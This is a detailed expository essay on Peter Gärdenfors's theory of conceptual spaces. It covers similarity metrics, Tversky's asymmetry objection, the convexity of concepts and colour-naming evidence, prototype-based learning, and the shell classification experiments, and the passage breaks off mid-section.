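# Peter Gärdenfors's "Conceptual Spaces: The Geometry of Thought"

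## The book's question and its geometry of similarity

*Conceptual Spaces: The Geometry of Thought* (MIT Press, 2000), by Peter Gärdenfors, is about how minds and machines represent information. Its central proposal is that a concept is best modelled as a region in a space. Each dimension of the space is a respect in which things can resemble each other, and the distance between two points represents how different two things are. Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund University, trained as a logician. Before this book he was known mostly for his work on belief revision, the formal study of how a body of beliefs should change when new information comes in.

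Gärdenfors recalled in a BJKS Podcast interview, *Peter Gärdenfors*, that he had learned to treat knowledge as logical formulas and computer programs, and then ran into problems with both once he began to study artificial intelligence. *Conceptual Spaces* partly departs from that training. Its eight chapters start from dimensions and go on to properties, concepts, the meanings of words, induction and computation. The later chapters all depend on the geometry in the first.

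### Three levels and two aims

Cognitive science at the time had two main ways of modelling representations. On the symbolic approach, thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, as in a computer program or a logical proof. On the connectionist approach, knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between many simple units in an artificial neural network. Gärdenfors calls the connectionist level subconceptual and puts a third, conceptual level between it and the symbolic level.

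Gärdenfors argued that symbols handle similarity badly. Nothing in the words "red", "orange" and "blue" makes the first two closer to each other than to the third, so a programmer has to add that fact by hand. The neural networks of the 1990s could pick up patterns without definitions, but he objected that they needed a great many examples and that it was hard to tell what they had learned. Children often need only a few examples of a new word, and he thought geometry could help explain why.

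*Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004), a short restatement of the theory, treats the three levels as descriptions of one system at different resolutions. When a person sees a ripe tomato, we can describe what happens as a pattern of neural activity, a location in a space of colours or the use of the word "red", and we don't need to choose between these descriptions. A successful neural network is therefore no evidence against conceptual spaces, but the middle level is justified only if it explains something the other two leave unclear.

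Gärdenfors also separates an explanatory aim from a constructive one. The explanatory aim is to account for the cognition of humans and other animals, and the dimensions are then theoretical entities that experiments can support or undermine. The constructive aim is to build artificial systems, for which a dimension is a design choice, and a good one if the robot works. He puts the constructive aim first, though he expects work on each aim to inform the other. Evidence that people's similarity judgments don't fit the theory therefore counts against it as psychology, but may not matter to an engineer.

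### Dimensions, domains and spaces

A quality dimension is a respect in which things can be judged more or less alike, such as temperature, weight or pitch. Gärdenfors means the word "dimension" literally, so each one has a geometric structure, or at least an ordering. Weight is the simplest case. It has a zero point and runs upward without limit, which makes it a half-line. (Even this much is open to revision: he notes that some chemists of the phlogiston period considered negative weights to rescue their theory.)

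Pitch has more structure than a single line from low to high can show. A natural tone contains higher harmonics as well as its basic frequency, and tones that share harmonics sound alike. The octave shares the most harmonics with a given tone, followed by the fifth and then the fourth. Two notes an octave apart therefore sound alike even though they are far apart on the line.

Colour is the example the book uses most. In *Representing actions and functional properties in conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors describes it with three dimensions. Hue is a circle that goes from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Saturation runs from grey to full intensity, and brightness from black to white. Together they form a spindle-shaped solid, with brightness as the vertical axis, saturation as the distance from that axis and hue as the position around it. The circle of hues is tilted because yellow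 is nearer to white than blue is.

The geometry of taste is less settled. Hans Henning proposed in 1916 that tastes form a tetrahedron with saline, sour, sweet and bitter at the corners. He thought that any taste mixes at most three of the four, so every taste lies on the surface. Other researchers propose more than four basic tastes, and Gärdenfors leaves the matter open. He insists only that taste has some structure, since it makes sense to say that a walnut tastes more like a hazelnut than like popcorn. Some dimensions are not continuous. In a family tree of species, the distance between two animals can be the length of the path that joins them, so whales are closer to rats than to fish.

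Two dimensions are integral if an object can't be given a value on one without being given a value on the other, as with the hue and brightness of a colour. Otherwise they are separable, as with size and hue. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024) defines a domain as a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all others. Colour and ordinary space are both domains. A conceptual space consists of one or more domains and a distance function. Objects are points in the space, and concepts are regions of it. *Conceptual Spaces* adds that the regions for natural concepts should be convex.

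These dimensions are meant to be phenomenal, meaning that they describe how things seem to a perceiver, and psychological measurement has to establish their structure. Scientific dimensions belong to a theory of the world and can differ in shape from phenomenal ones. Wavelength is a line with red light near one end and violet near the other, while hue is a circle on which red and violet are neighbours. In Newtonian mechanics, a particle is a point in an eight-dimensional conceptual space, with three dimensions for position, three for force and one each for time and mass. People feel weight, but mass has hardly any counterpart in perception.

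Gärdenfors gives several origins for the dimensions of conceptual spaces and does not claim that they exclude one another. Some dimensions, such as colour, pitch and ordinary space, are innate or develop very early. He takes from W. V. O. Quine the argument that some must be innate, because a creature to whom all stimuli were equally alike could never form a habit. Children learn others. In Jean Piaget's experiments on conservation, small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and they separate the two only at about five. Other dimensions depend on culture, such as time, which some societies conceive of as a circle. Scientists introduce more, and Gärdenfors sees no difference in principle between a child separating volume from height and Newton separating mass from weight.

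The list is plausible, but a researcher cannot use it to determine which dimensions a given person uses to think about, say, chairs. Researchers usually do this with multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that infers dimensions from judgments of similarity. People rate how alike the items in each pair are, and a computer looks for an arrangement of points in which similar items lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Starting with one dimension, the researcher adds more one at a time until another hardly improves the fit. The technique comes from psychology, above all from the work of Roger Shepard, who argued that such methods can extract a space with few dimensions wherever people can grade things by similarity.

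Moullec and Douven (2024), in *Cheaper Spaces*, describe this as still the most common procedure. Researchers also use other statistical techniques, use data on how often people mistake one item for another, or ask participants to arrange items on a surface so that the distances reflect how similar the items seem. Collecting similarity judgments is expensive, since twenty items make 190 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and there is often no way to place a new item in the finished space. Moullec and Douven try using ready-made semantic vector spaces instead, and find that some of them approximate human similarity judgments quickly and at low cost.

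Multidimensional scaling will produce some arrangement for almost any table of ratings, so the arrangement alone is weak evidence that people represent the items in a mental space. How well it fits the ratings and whether it predicts judgments about new items count for more. Gärdenfors conceded in 2004 that the main obstacle to applications was ignorance of the relevant dimensions. Researchers knew the structure of a number of perceptual domains, but only rarely the metric. They had a very sketchy understanding of how people perceive shape, which matters for nearly every concept of a physical object.

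### Similarity as distance

A metric is the rule that gives the distance between two points. One formula covers the usual candidates:

d(x, y) = (Σ w_i |x_i − y_i|^p)^(1/p)

Here x_i and y_i are the positions of the two objects on dimension i, and w_i is the weight of that dimension. When p = 2, the formula gives the Euclidean metric, which measures distance along a straight line. When p = 1, it gives the city-block metric, which adds up the differences on each dimension, like the distance walked along a grid of streets.

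Suppose two objects, X and Y, differ by 3 on one dimension and by 4 on another, and both weights are 1. Their Euclidean distance is √(9 + 16) = 5, and their city-block distance is 3 + 4 = 7. The choice of metric can change which objects count as most alike. Suppose a third object, Z, differs from X by 6 on the first dimension and not at all on the second. X is then closer to Y under the Euclidean metric (5 against 6) but closer to Z under the city-block metric (6 against 7). So which metric to use is an empirical matter. Psychologists commonly use the Euclidean metric for integral dimensions and the city-block metric for separable ones. Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, reports that Gärdenfors argues for using the Euclidean metric with integral dimensions because it fits the data on them better.

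Changing the weights of the dimensions can also change which objects count as more similar. If we keep the Euclidean metric but raise the weight of the second dimension from 1 to 4, the distance from X to Y grows to √(9 + 64), about 8.5, while the distance from X to Z stays at 6, so Z is now more similar to X than Y is. Which properties matter depends on who is comparing, as in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of baggage at an airport. A spectator sorts the bags by shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Gärdenfors calls the importance of a domain its salience. He defines it as the degree of attention the domain receives, and he expects it to vary with context.

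Gärdenfors and Williams, in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, note that similarity need not fall linearly with distance and may decay exponentially. The formula is then s(x, y) = e^(−c·d(x, y)), where c sets how quickly similarity falls. If c is 0.5, similarity is 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.37 at distance 2, but 0.08 at distance 5 and 0.05 at distance 6. The same increase in distance therefore reduces similarity much more when two things are close together than when they are far apart.

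### Tversky's objection

More than twenty years before the book came out, the psychologist Amos Tversky challenged the idea that similarity can be treated as distance. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) pointed out that any distance has to satisfy three axioms, and he doubted each of them as a claim about similarity. The first, minimality, implies that everything is equally similar to itself, but people recognise some identical pairs as identical more often than others. The triangle inequality limits how far apart two things can be if each is close to a third. Tversky countered that Jamaica is like Cuba, and Cuba (in 1977) like Russia, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. He did not regard this as a strict refutation.

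He mainly challenged symmetry, the axiom that the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. He drew up 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, and first asked 69 Israeli students which order they preferred for stating the similarity. For one pair, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. Then two groups of 77 students, who saw each pair in opposite orders, rated how similar the first country was to the second on a 20-point scale. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first (t(20) = 2.92, p < .01).

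The asymmetry was small, averaging 0.42 of a point over all the pairs in Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity*. China's similarity to North Korea averaged 13.13, and North Korea's similarity to China about 14.2. Some pairs differed in the opposite direction. For example, students rated Japan as more like the Philippines than the Philippines were like Japan.

Tversky's own theory replaces distance with a comparison of features. It treats objects a and b as sets of features A and B, and the similarity of a to b is θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A), where f measures how salient a set of features is. Shared features increase similarity, and features peculiar to either object reduce it. If people attend more to the object they are asked about than to the one they compare it with, α is larger than β, so the first object's peculiar features get more weight. The students presumably knew more about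 China, so its peculiar features reduce similarity more when it comes first.

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend Tversky's finding of asymmetry but could not reproduce it. In their first experiment, different American students rated pairs of countries in each direction on a 9-point scale. The average ratings, 5.48 one way and 5.39 the other, did not differ reliably, and neither did those for the five pairs taken from Tversky. A second experiment, with 30 varied pairs and 261 students, also failed to reproduce the effect. The asymmetry appeared only when each person rated both directions, one right after the other (4.22 against 3.97), which may well prompt people to look for a difference.

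This weakens the best-known example more than the objection itself, because Tversky had other evidence that did not depend on ratings. He had 32 people look at two letters flashed in succession and report whether they were the same. They wrongly accepted a letter as matching the standard on 17.1% of trials when the standard contained it, as E contains F, and on 12.4% when it contained the standard. He also cited Eleanor Rosch, who had people place colours on a board to show how different they seemed. They placed an off-red closer to a pure red than they placed a pure red to an off-red. The colour result is more awkward for Gärdenfors, because geometry is supposed to work best for colour. Tversky granted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

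The exponential rule can't account for asymmetric similarity judgments, since any function of a symmetric distance is also symmetric. Gärdenfors instead explains them by letting the weights of the dimensions change. Decock and Douven elaborate on this reply in *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared*, arguing that asking how similar North Korea is to China could involve one set of spaces or distances, and asking how similar China is to North Korea another. Distance is still symmetric within each comparison, and the asymmetry arises because it is measured differently for the two questions.

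The reply is coherent and also handles Goodman's airport example, but it allows an asymmetry in either direction. Suppose X is China and Y is North Korea, 3 and 4 apart on two dimensions as before. If asking about North Korea first gives both dimensions a weight of 1, the distance is 5. If asking about China first raises the second weight to 4, the distance is about 8.5, which gives the asymmetry Tversky found. Swapping the two sets of weights gives the opposite asymmetry, so the theory does not predict which one will occur. Tversky's model also has adjustable weights and a free choice of features, but he tied the direction of the effect to a single assumption about attention and checked separately which country was more prominent. Gärdenfors could adopt a similar rule, for instance that the object named first determines which dimensions count, but the same failed replications would then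 count against his theory.

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky has defended another repair, which keeps the distances fixed and attributes the asymmetry to a bias toward particular items. This repair also has a drawback, because similarity judgments then no longer depend on distance alone. Either repair makes the scaling procedure harder to interpret. Averaging the judgments from both orders of comparison before looking for a space removes the asymmetry in advance, while keeping them separate may produce two spaces for the same set of countries.

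## Properties and concepts as convex regions

Gärdenfors requires natural properties to be convex regions of a similarity space, which means that any point between two members of a region also belongs to it. Without a restriction of this kind, any scattered set of points could count as a concept, and the space would explain little about concepts.

### From possible worlds to regions

The proposal is an alternative to a definition from logic. Gärdenfors (1995), in *Meanings as Conceptual Structures*, writes that intensional semantics, the theory of meaning he had studied as a logician, defines a property as a function from possible worlds to sets of objects. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and the function for "red" gives the set of things that are red in each world. He objects mainly that this definition allows far too many properties.

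Gärdenfors takes his example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who invented the predicates "cat*" and "mat*". In worlds where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, cats* are cherries and mats* are trees. In worlds where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats* are cats and mats* are mats. In all other worlds, cats* are cherries and mats* are quarks. "A cat* is on a mat*" is therefore true in exactly the worlds where "A cat is on a mat" is true. If the meaning of a sentence depends only on the worlds in which it is true, the two sentences mean the same thing.

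Putnam concluded that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not determine what the words in them refer to, whereas Gärdenfors concluded that logicians had the wrong idea of a property. On his account, whether something is a cat depends on where it lies in a space of shapes and other qualities. No region of that space corresponds to Putnam's cat*, because whether something is a cat* depends on what is happening to cherries elsewhere.

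Gärdenfors proposes, as Criterion P, that a natural property is a convex region of a single domain. Red is a convex region of the colour spindle, so if a crimson and a scarlet both count as red, every shade between them does too. Gärdenfors thinks most adjectives express properties in this sense, and he predicts that no language has an adjective meaning "long and hot", because length and temperature are separate domains.

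Most nouns express concepts that involve several domains. Criterion C defines a natural concept as a set of regions in a number of domains, together with salience weights for the domains and information about how the regions are correlated. The book uses only the word "regions", but later statements of the criterion add "convex", and critics have mostly discussed that stronger version. The concept of an apple includes red, yellow and green in the colour domain, a roundish shape, a range of tastes from sweet to sour and a smooth texture. The correlations capture, for example, how a fruit's colour and taste change together as it ripens. The weights can distinguish concepts that apply to the same things. For example, "roe" and "caviar" both denote fish eggs, but biology matters more to the first concept and food to the second.

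### What lies between what

Gärdenfors considered two weaker restrictions before settling on convexity. A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path inside it. It is star-shaped if it has a centre from which the line to every other point stays inside the region. In a convex region, every point is such a centre. Every convex region is therefore star-shaped, and every star-shaped region is connected. A ring is connected but not star-shaped, because the line from any point to the opposite side crosses the hole. A five-pointed star is star-shaped but not convex, because the line between two neighbouring tips runs outside it. In one dimension, all three restrictions require an unbroken interval.

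Whether a region is convex depends on what "between" means. In a flat slice across the colour spindle, saturation runs from 0 at the centre to 1 at the edge. A colour word might cover a quarter of the outer ring, with hues from 0 to 90 degrees and saturations from 0.8 to 1. The straight line between the region's two outer corners has its midpoint at a saturation of about 0.71, which is too grey to be in the region, so the region isn't convex. In polar coordinates, a colour lies between two others if its hue and its saturation both do. The midpoint is then a fully saturated colour at 45 degrees, which is in the region, and the region is convex.

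Criterion P has no definite meaning until someone specifies the betweenness relation, and that choice has to be based on judgments of similarity. Otherwise, a researcher could redraw the coordinates after seeing the categories and make almost any unbroken region without holes convex.

### The argument from prototypes

Gärdenfors connects convexity with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory. People judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. They consider a robin, for example, a more typical bird than a penguin. Gärdenfors argues that a convex region has a centre of gravity, and that closeness to it can represent how typical a member is. Conversely, if people store a prototype for each category and assign every new item to the nearest one, they divide the space into a Voronoi tessellation, whose cells are always convex under the Euclidean metric.

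The proof is short. Let p and q be two prototypes. A point x is at least as close to p as to q when

|x − p|² ≤ |x − q|²

Multiplying out both sides gives |x|² on each. These terms cancel and leave

2x·(q − p) ≤ |q|² − |p|²

This condition is linear in x, so the points that satisfy it form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary midway between p and q. The cell of p contains the points that satisfy the condition for every other prototype, so it is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space is convex, so if two points lie in all of them, the line segment between those points does too. The cell is therefore convex.

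Hernández Conde objects that prototypes require only star-shaped regions, since typicality can fall with distance from the centre of a star-shaped region just as it can in a convex one. The nearest-prototype rule also guarantees only star-shaped regions if the metric is left open. Suppose an object O is nearest to prototype P, and A lies on the line between O and P. If another prototype Q were nearer to A than P is, the route from O through A to Q would be shorter than the distance from O to P, so O would be nearer to Q than to P. A therefore belongs with P, which makes the region star-shaped. This holds for the Euclidean metric, the city-block metric and every metric between them.

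The proof of convexity relies on a cancellation that doesn't occur with the city-block metric, so categories under that metric can fail to be convex. Suppose one prototype is at (0, 0) and another is at (8, 4). The point (5, 0) is at distance 5 from the first and 7 from the second, and the point (1, 8) is at distances 9 and 11, so both belong to the first category. Their midpoint, (3, 4), is at distances 7 and 5, so it belongs to the second category, and the first is therefore not convex.

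Gärdenfors can answer that a property lies within one domain, where the dimensions are integral and the Euclidean metric applies. Hernández Conde replies that psychologists classify dimensions as integral partly by how well the Euclidean metric fits them, so integrality is not independent evidence for the metric. The fit is also imperfect. In a 1972 study, the psychologists S. Handel and S. Imai found that the best exponent for integral dimensions was 1.7, whereas the Euclidean exponent is 2. With an exponent of 1.7, the cells can fail to be convex. The departure from convexity may be slight, though, and would then be hard to detect in people's naming.

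Weighting the prototypes can break convexity even when the metric is Euclidean. Regions stay convex if only the dimensions are weighted and the same weights apply throughout the space, because stretching an axis leaves straight lines straight. Prototypes might need different weights because, for example, someone who has met hundreds of dogs and hardly any foxes may be more likely to call an ambiguous animal a dog. Hernández Conde suggests multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples of that category the person has met. The factor is 2 for a single example and approaches 1 as n grows.

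If the dog prototype is at 0 on a line, with weight 1, and the fox prototype is at 3, with weight 2, then a point x is a dog when |x| ≤ 2|x − 3|. Between the prototypes this means x ≤ 6 − 2x, so the dog category extends up to 2. Beyond the fox prototype it means x ≤ 2x − 6, so the category starts again at 6. The category is therefore not connected, and so not convex. Hernández Conde's fallback of star-shaped regions fails here too, since his proof assumed unweighted distances.

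The example refutes the idea that Euclidean distance guarantees convexity, but it is less persuasive as psychology. The rule classes an animal at 7 as a dog, even though it differs from a dog in the same direction as a fox does, and by more. Gärdenfors answered that he knew of no psychological data supporting such a rule.

### Economy, colour words and communication

The argument from cognitive economy starts with Roger Shepard's suggestion that evolution would have favoured categories without oddly shaped boundaries. Gärdenfors added that a Voronoi tessellation takes little effort to use. A person with ten colour categories needs to remember only ten points, the prototypes, and can classify a new shade by comparing it with each. Hernández Conde accepts that this is economical but attributes the economy to the prototypes, since ten points are just as easy to remember when the metric is city-block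 and the resulting cells are not convex.

He asks for a separate reason to think that convex regions are easier to handle. In *Ease of learning explains semantic universals*, Szymanik describes work with Shane Steinert-Threlkeld that offers one. They tested how well simple neural networks learned the words of artificial colour naming systems, and they argue that ease of learning explains why colour words denote convex regions. This is the right sort of evidence, but it is limited to neural networks and colour words.

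Colour also provides the best direct evidence. Gärdenfors predicted that no language has a single word for just the hues that English speakers call "green" and "orange". In his 1995 paper he derived this from connectedness, because such a word would cover two separate regions of the colour space. Confirming the prediction would therefore not favour convexity over the weaker restrictions.

In *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets*, Jäger (2010) directly tested whether colour categories are convex. He used the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies name 330 colour chips. He simplified the data with principal component analysis, which reduces a large table to its main patterns, and kept only the few features that dominate colour naming. He then checked the shape of the categories in CIELAB, a standard three-dimensional model of perceived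 colour. The results supported the hypothesis, and in *Colors, features and power laws* Jäger describes the regions as convex "with a good approximation". Because he simplified the data before the test, he may have removed some irregular boundaries along with the noise.

This test may be fairly easy to pass. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, scored each category in the same survey by dividing its size by that of the smallest convex region containing it. The actual naming systems scored high. Imel and Zaslavsky then shifted each system around the hue circle in 39 steps, and the shifted systems also scored high, though no language in the survey uses them. Only 13% of the actual systems were more convex than all their shifted versions.

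By contrast, 93% were more efficient than all their shifted versions, meaning that their words convey nearly as much about a colour as any equally complex system could. Compact categories should stay compact when shifted, so the 13% is not evidence that colour words fail to be convex. But it does mean that convexity cannot explain why the boundaries between colour words fall where they do. Gärdenfors never claimed that convexity was sufficient for a natural property.

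The remaining argument is that convex categories help people communicate. In *Convex Meanings and Evolutionary Stability*, Jäger derives convexity from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful behaviour spreads through a population. In such models, a speaker sees a point in the space, such as a shade, and has fewer words than there are points. The hearer guesses the point from the word, and both do better when the guess is closer. As successful habits spread, each word acquires a typical interpretation, and speakers do best to use the word whose interpretation is nearest to the point they see. The result is a Voronoi tessellation, even though speakers and hearers start without prototypes.

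Hernández Conde calls the appeal to such models circular, because Jäger assumes a Euclidean metric, which already guarantees that the cells are convex. His objection holds for convexity, but the model still explains how categories with centres could arise from use.

Convexity also does not guarantee efficient communication. Imel and Zaslavsky generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour systems, and a large number were highly inefficient. Skinner had concluded in a thesis on colour naming that convexity is an essential feature of efficient systems. The two findings are nearly compatible for colour, since Imel and Zaslavsky's most efficient systems were also mostly convex, with occasional violations.

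Their proof that an optimal system can be non-convex uses an artificial case in which a speaker tells a friend either to go straight, meaning forward or backward, or to turn, meaning left or right. Each category consists of two opposite parts of the circle of directions, so neither is convex. Gärdenfors could answer that the proof assumes speakers who treat opposite directions as exactly alike. In a space built from those speakers' similarity judgments, forward and backward would be the same point, and both categories would be convex.

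### Convexity as an empirical law

In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, his reply to Hernández Conde, Gärdenfors complains that most of the objections take the same form, inferring that convexity lacks support because an assumption that would imply it could be false. He does not try to prove that concepts must be convex, and he never meant the claim to hold by necessity. The version he published in 2019 calls it an "empirically testable law", and he counts it as a strength that convexity could fail in many ways.

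Gärdenfors concedes that prototype theory alone leads only to star-shaped regions. Convexity is a further hypothesis, which he applies even where there are no prototypes. For example, there is no most typical length, but "long" still covers an unbroken stretch of the dimension. He also denies that all categories come from Voronoi tessellations, since that would conflict with convexity under non-Euclidean metrics. This makes his position consistent, but he loses the arguments that would have made convexity likely in advance, so his case depends more on the evidence.

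Hernández Conde pointed out that an apple has a dent at the stem, so its outline is not convex. Gärdenfors replies that this confuses the shape of an apple with the region of apple shapes. The claim is that any shape between two apple shapes is also an apple shape, and a dented object can be a point in a convex region. This is correct, but his illustration gives it little support. He supposes that apples are epicycloids, the dented curves in Hernández Conde's example, and that they differ only in a radius r, whose values form an interval. Changing r changes the curve's size but not its shape, so all the apples in the illustration have the same shape.

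The other case is swans, which are black or white. These colours are separate regions of the colour space, with grey between them. Gärdenfors answers that colour does not determine whether a bird is a swan, while shape presumably does. If explorers found a yellow bird that was otherwise like a swan, they would call it a swan, as Europeans did with the black swans of Australia. The concept therefore covers the whole colour domain, which is convex.

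This is plausible for swans, but it needs a rule for which domains determine a concept. If a domain stops counting whenever the members form separate groups in it, no observation could contradict the theory. Species whose males and females look very different are a harder case, because they may form separate groups in the shape domain itself.

Gärdenfors admits that his prediction about shapes is "not directly testable" until he specifies the structure of the shape domain. The same is true of any domain whose structure is unknown. For example, Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, has words that apply to both grandparents and grandchildren. Imel and Zaslavsky count these words as non-convex because parents and children come between grandparents and grandchildren on a family tree. But if speakers compare relatives by how many generations away they are, grandparents and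 grandchildren are both two generations away, and the words are convex. Without independent evidence of how speakers compare their relatives, the example is not evidence for or against convexity.

Convexity can be tested for colour because researchers had a model of the space before they examined the words. In other domains, they can test it if they construct the space from similarity judgments before looking at the categories. Igor Douven did something close to this with the shapes of containers. Imel and Zaslavsky report that the items people found typical of each category formed mostly convex regions in a space obtained by multidimensional scaling. Convexity can therefore be tested for a narrow range of shapes, even though nobody has a space for shape in general.

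### Concepts that span several domains

Most of the support for convexity comes from single-domain concepts, above all those expressed by colour words. Concepts such as dog, apple and car combine many domains and are at least as central to human thought. Even if a concept's region in each domain is convex, that doesn't determine what region it occupies in the combined space.

Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018) argue in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* that a concept's region should often not be convex. Their example uses age and height to separate children from adults. Age and height are different domains, so their distances combine by the city-block metric. Under that metric, a point lies between two others if it lies anywhere in the box that has them as opposite corners, and the only convex regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. If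 the category of children contains a two-year-old who is 0.85 metres tall and a thirteen-year-old who is 1.60 metres tall, a convex region must also include a two-year-old who is 1.60 metres tall, so it cannot represent the fact that children get taller as they get older.

Bechberger and Kühnberger instead build a concept from several overlapping boxes that share a central area. The union is star-shaped, and the shared area can serve as the prototype. A tall, narrow box and a low, wide one can together leave out the corners that contain hardly any children. Membership is graded and falls exponentially with distance from the union. Using the Euclidean metric throughout would also let the region slope, but they reject this, partly because the city-block metric fits human judgments better when several domains are involved. They designed the scheme for artificial intelligence and do not claim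 that people represent concepts this way.

Gärdenfors could keep the box, because Criterion C stores correlations separately from the regions. A two-year-old who was 1.60 metres tall would be astonishing but still a child, so the box may correctly define who counts as a child and leave out only which combinations of age and height are likely. But the correlations would then no longer be part of the geometry, and the book gives no concrete way of representing them.

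Hernández Conde quotes Gärdenfors as accepting that "mountain" covers a roughly triangular region of width and height, since a very high formation is a mountain whatever its width, while a low and wide one may not be. A triangle is convex if straight lines define betweenness, but not if width and height are separable and the city-block metric applies. Hernández Conde adds that nothing in the theory prevents the sloping side from curving inwards, which would make the region non-convex by either standard.

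## Learning concepts and making inductions

By the end of high school, teenagers understand 50,000 to 60,000 words of their first language, which means they learn nine or ten new words a day throughout childhood. Gärdenfors calls this speed an enigma. In *Concept learning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (Gärdenfors, 2017), he argues that geometry explains it better than symbols or neural networks do.

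### Does learning need geometry?

Gärdenfors argues that learning a concept means generalising from its examples to whatever resembles them. On his account, symbols do not represent resemblance, and neural networks can learn it, but slowly and in a form that is hard to interpret. A conceptual space represents resemblance directly, as distance.

Research on perception gives good support to the idea that learners generalise by similarity. Roger Shepard applied the exponential rule for similarity to how readily learners extend a response from one thing to another, and it fits data from many stimuli and species. But people also learn rules. Gärdenfors's *Three Levels of Inductive Inference* (1992) discusses a textbook program that has to identify a hidden class of playing cards, such as the black numbered ones. The program ignores how similar the cards are. It lists the permitted combinations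 of "black", "red", "numbered" and "face" and deletes those that the examples contradict. Gärdenfors objects that the programmer has already supplied "black" and "numbered", and that a theory of learning should explain how people acquire such basic concepts. His premise that learners generalise by similarity is therefore more secure for basic concepts than for ones that people define by combining others.

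The premise about symbols is true of bare words, but a list of features is also symbolic, and Tversky calculated similarity from such lists without any space. Symbolic models can also learn from a few examples. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* (Poth, 2023) describes models by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues in which a learner assigns probabilities to a word's possible meanings and revises them with Bayes' theorem. For example, a learner who hears "fep" applied to a Dalmatian might consider whether it means "Dalmatian" or "dog". If the examples are random draws from the concept, the likelihood of n examples is (1/size)^n, where size is the number of things the concept covers. In a world with 10 Dalmatians and 100 dogs, one Dalmatian example is 10 times as likely under the narrower meaning, and three are 1,000 times as likely.

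Poth argues that such models still need similarity. Tenenbaum and Fei Xu built their set of candidate meanings from adults' similarity ratings, and the probabilities do not explain why nobody considers "undetached slices of Dalmatian" as a meaning. Poth suggests that similarity spaces could give the hypotheses their content. Geometry would then still be important, since the space would determine which concepts a learner considers, but it would have a smaller role than Gärdenfors gives it because probability would do much of the learning.

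Gärdenfors criticized neural networks in 2024 on the grounds that a child can often learn a word from a single example, while systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT must train on billions. The comparison is uneven because a network needs those billions of examples to learn a language from nothing, whereas the child already has years of experience when they meet the new word. Since GPT-3 in 2020, trained large language models have also been able to sort new cases using a few labelled examples in a prompt, with no further training. Children still need far less language overall to reach the point where one example is enough, and that difference needs explaining. But it doesn't show that networks are slow to learn each new category.

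A network can use the distances between points to learn even if no one can interpret its dimensions. It learns no worse for this, though it is less useful as an explanation.

### From examples to prototypes

In Gärdenfors's learning rule, the learner averages the examples of each category along each dimension to get a prototype, then assigns each new case to the category with the nearest prototype. Suppose the examples of category A are at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 4), and those of category B are at (6, 2), (7, 1) and (8, 3). The prototypes are (2, 2) and (7, 2), and under the Euclidean metric the boundary is the line x = 4.5, so a case at (4.6, 2) belongs to B.

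If the learner now meets another A at (4, 2), the prototype of A moves to (2.5, 2) and the boundary moves to x = 4.75, so the case at (4.6, 2) becomes an A. This one example changes the category of every point between the old boundary and the new one, including points the learner has never encountered.

One example can also produce a poor boundary. If the learner knows the B prototype but has seen only the example of A at (1, 1), a case at (4, 2) is 3.16 from that example and 3 from the B prototype, so it is classified as B. Once the learner has seen all three original examples of A, the same case is classified as A. The rule also needs a contrasting concept, because a child whose only animal word was "dog" would have no boundary to stop the word from covering every animal.

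Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What Are Natural Concepts?*, also acknowledge that someone must already have sorted the examples before they can be averaged. A parent who says "dog" does this for the child, but averaging cannot explain where the parent's category came from. The space needs an explanation too. In *From Sensations to Concepts* (Gärdenfors, 2019), a separate learning process builds the perceptual domains by detecting what stays constant in the sensory input and reducing the number of dimensions. A space therefore supplies similarity directly only once evolution or experience has built it, so the child is more like a trained network.

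### The shell experiments

Gärdenfors tests the averaging rule with experiments on shells, which he and Holmqvist first reported in *Concept Formation in Dimensional Spaces* (1994). Shells suited the purpose because a computer can draw realistic ones from three numbers, which control how openly the shell coils, how fast it grows along its axis and how fast its opening widens. Most people also don't know how biologists classify shells.

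Gärdenfors and Holmqvist compared four rules, including the nearest-prototype rule just described. The nearest-neighbour rule assigns a case to the category of the closest single example, and the average-distance rule assigns it to the category whose examples are closest on average. These rules can classify the same case differently. In the example with three As and three Bs, a case at (4.4, 1) is nearer to the A prototype, but its nearest neighbour is the B at (6, 2), and its average distance is 2.87 to the Bs and 3.04 to the As.

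They add a generalised Voronoi rule to account for some categories being broader than others, as "duck" covers more variety than "ostrich". The rule subtracts the standard deviation of a category's examples from the squared distance to its prototype. The As are more spread out than the Bs, so the boundary moves from 4.5 to about 4.55. Unlike the multiplied distances that Hernández Conde proposed, this subtraction keeps the boundaries straight and the regions convex.

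Three small pilot studies were meant to establish how people perceive differences between shells. In the second, the correlation between similarity judgments and distances was 0.30 at first, but rose to 0.92 when Gärdenfors and Holmqvist rescaled the dimensions to fit the answers. Because there were only 14 questions, much of that improvement could come from the fitting. The third pilot gave a similar pattern of scaling, with a best correlation of 0.80.

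In the first main experiment, 40 people, mostly students, classified new shells while four examples of each category lay in front of them. In the second, another 40 people learned the categories on a computer, under nonsense names, until their error rate fell below 10%. They then classified new shells without seeing the examples. The researchers chose shells near the category boundaries because the rules made different predictions there.

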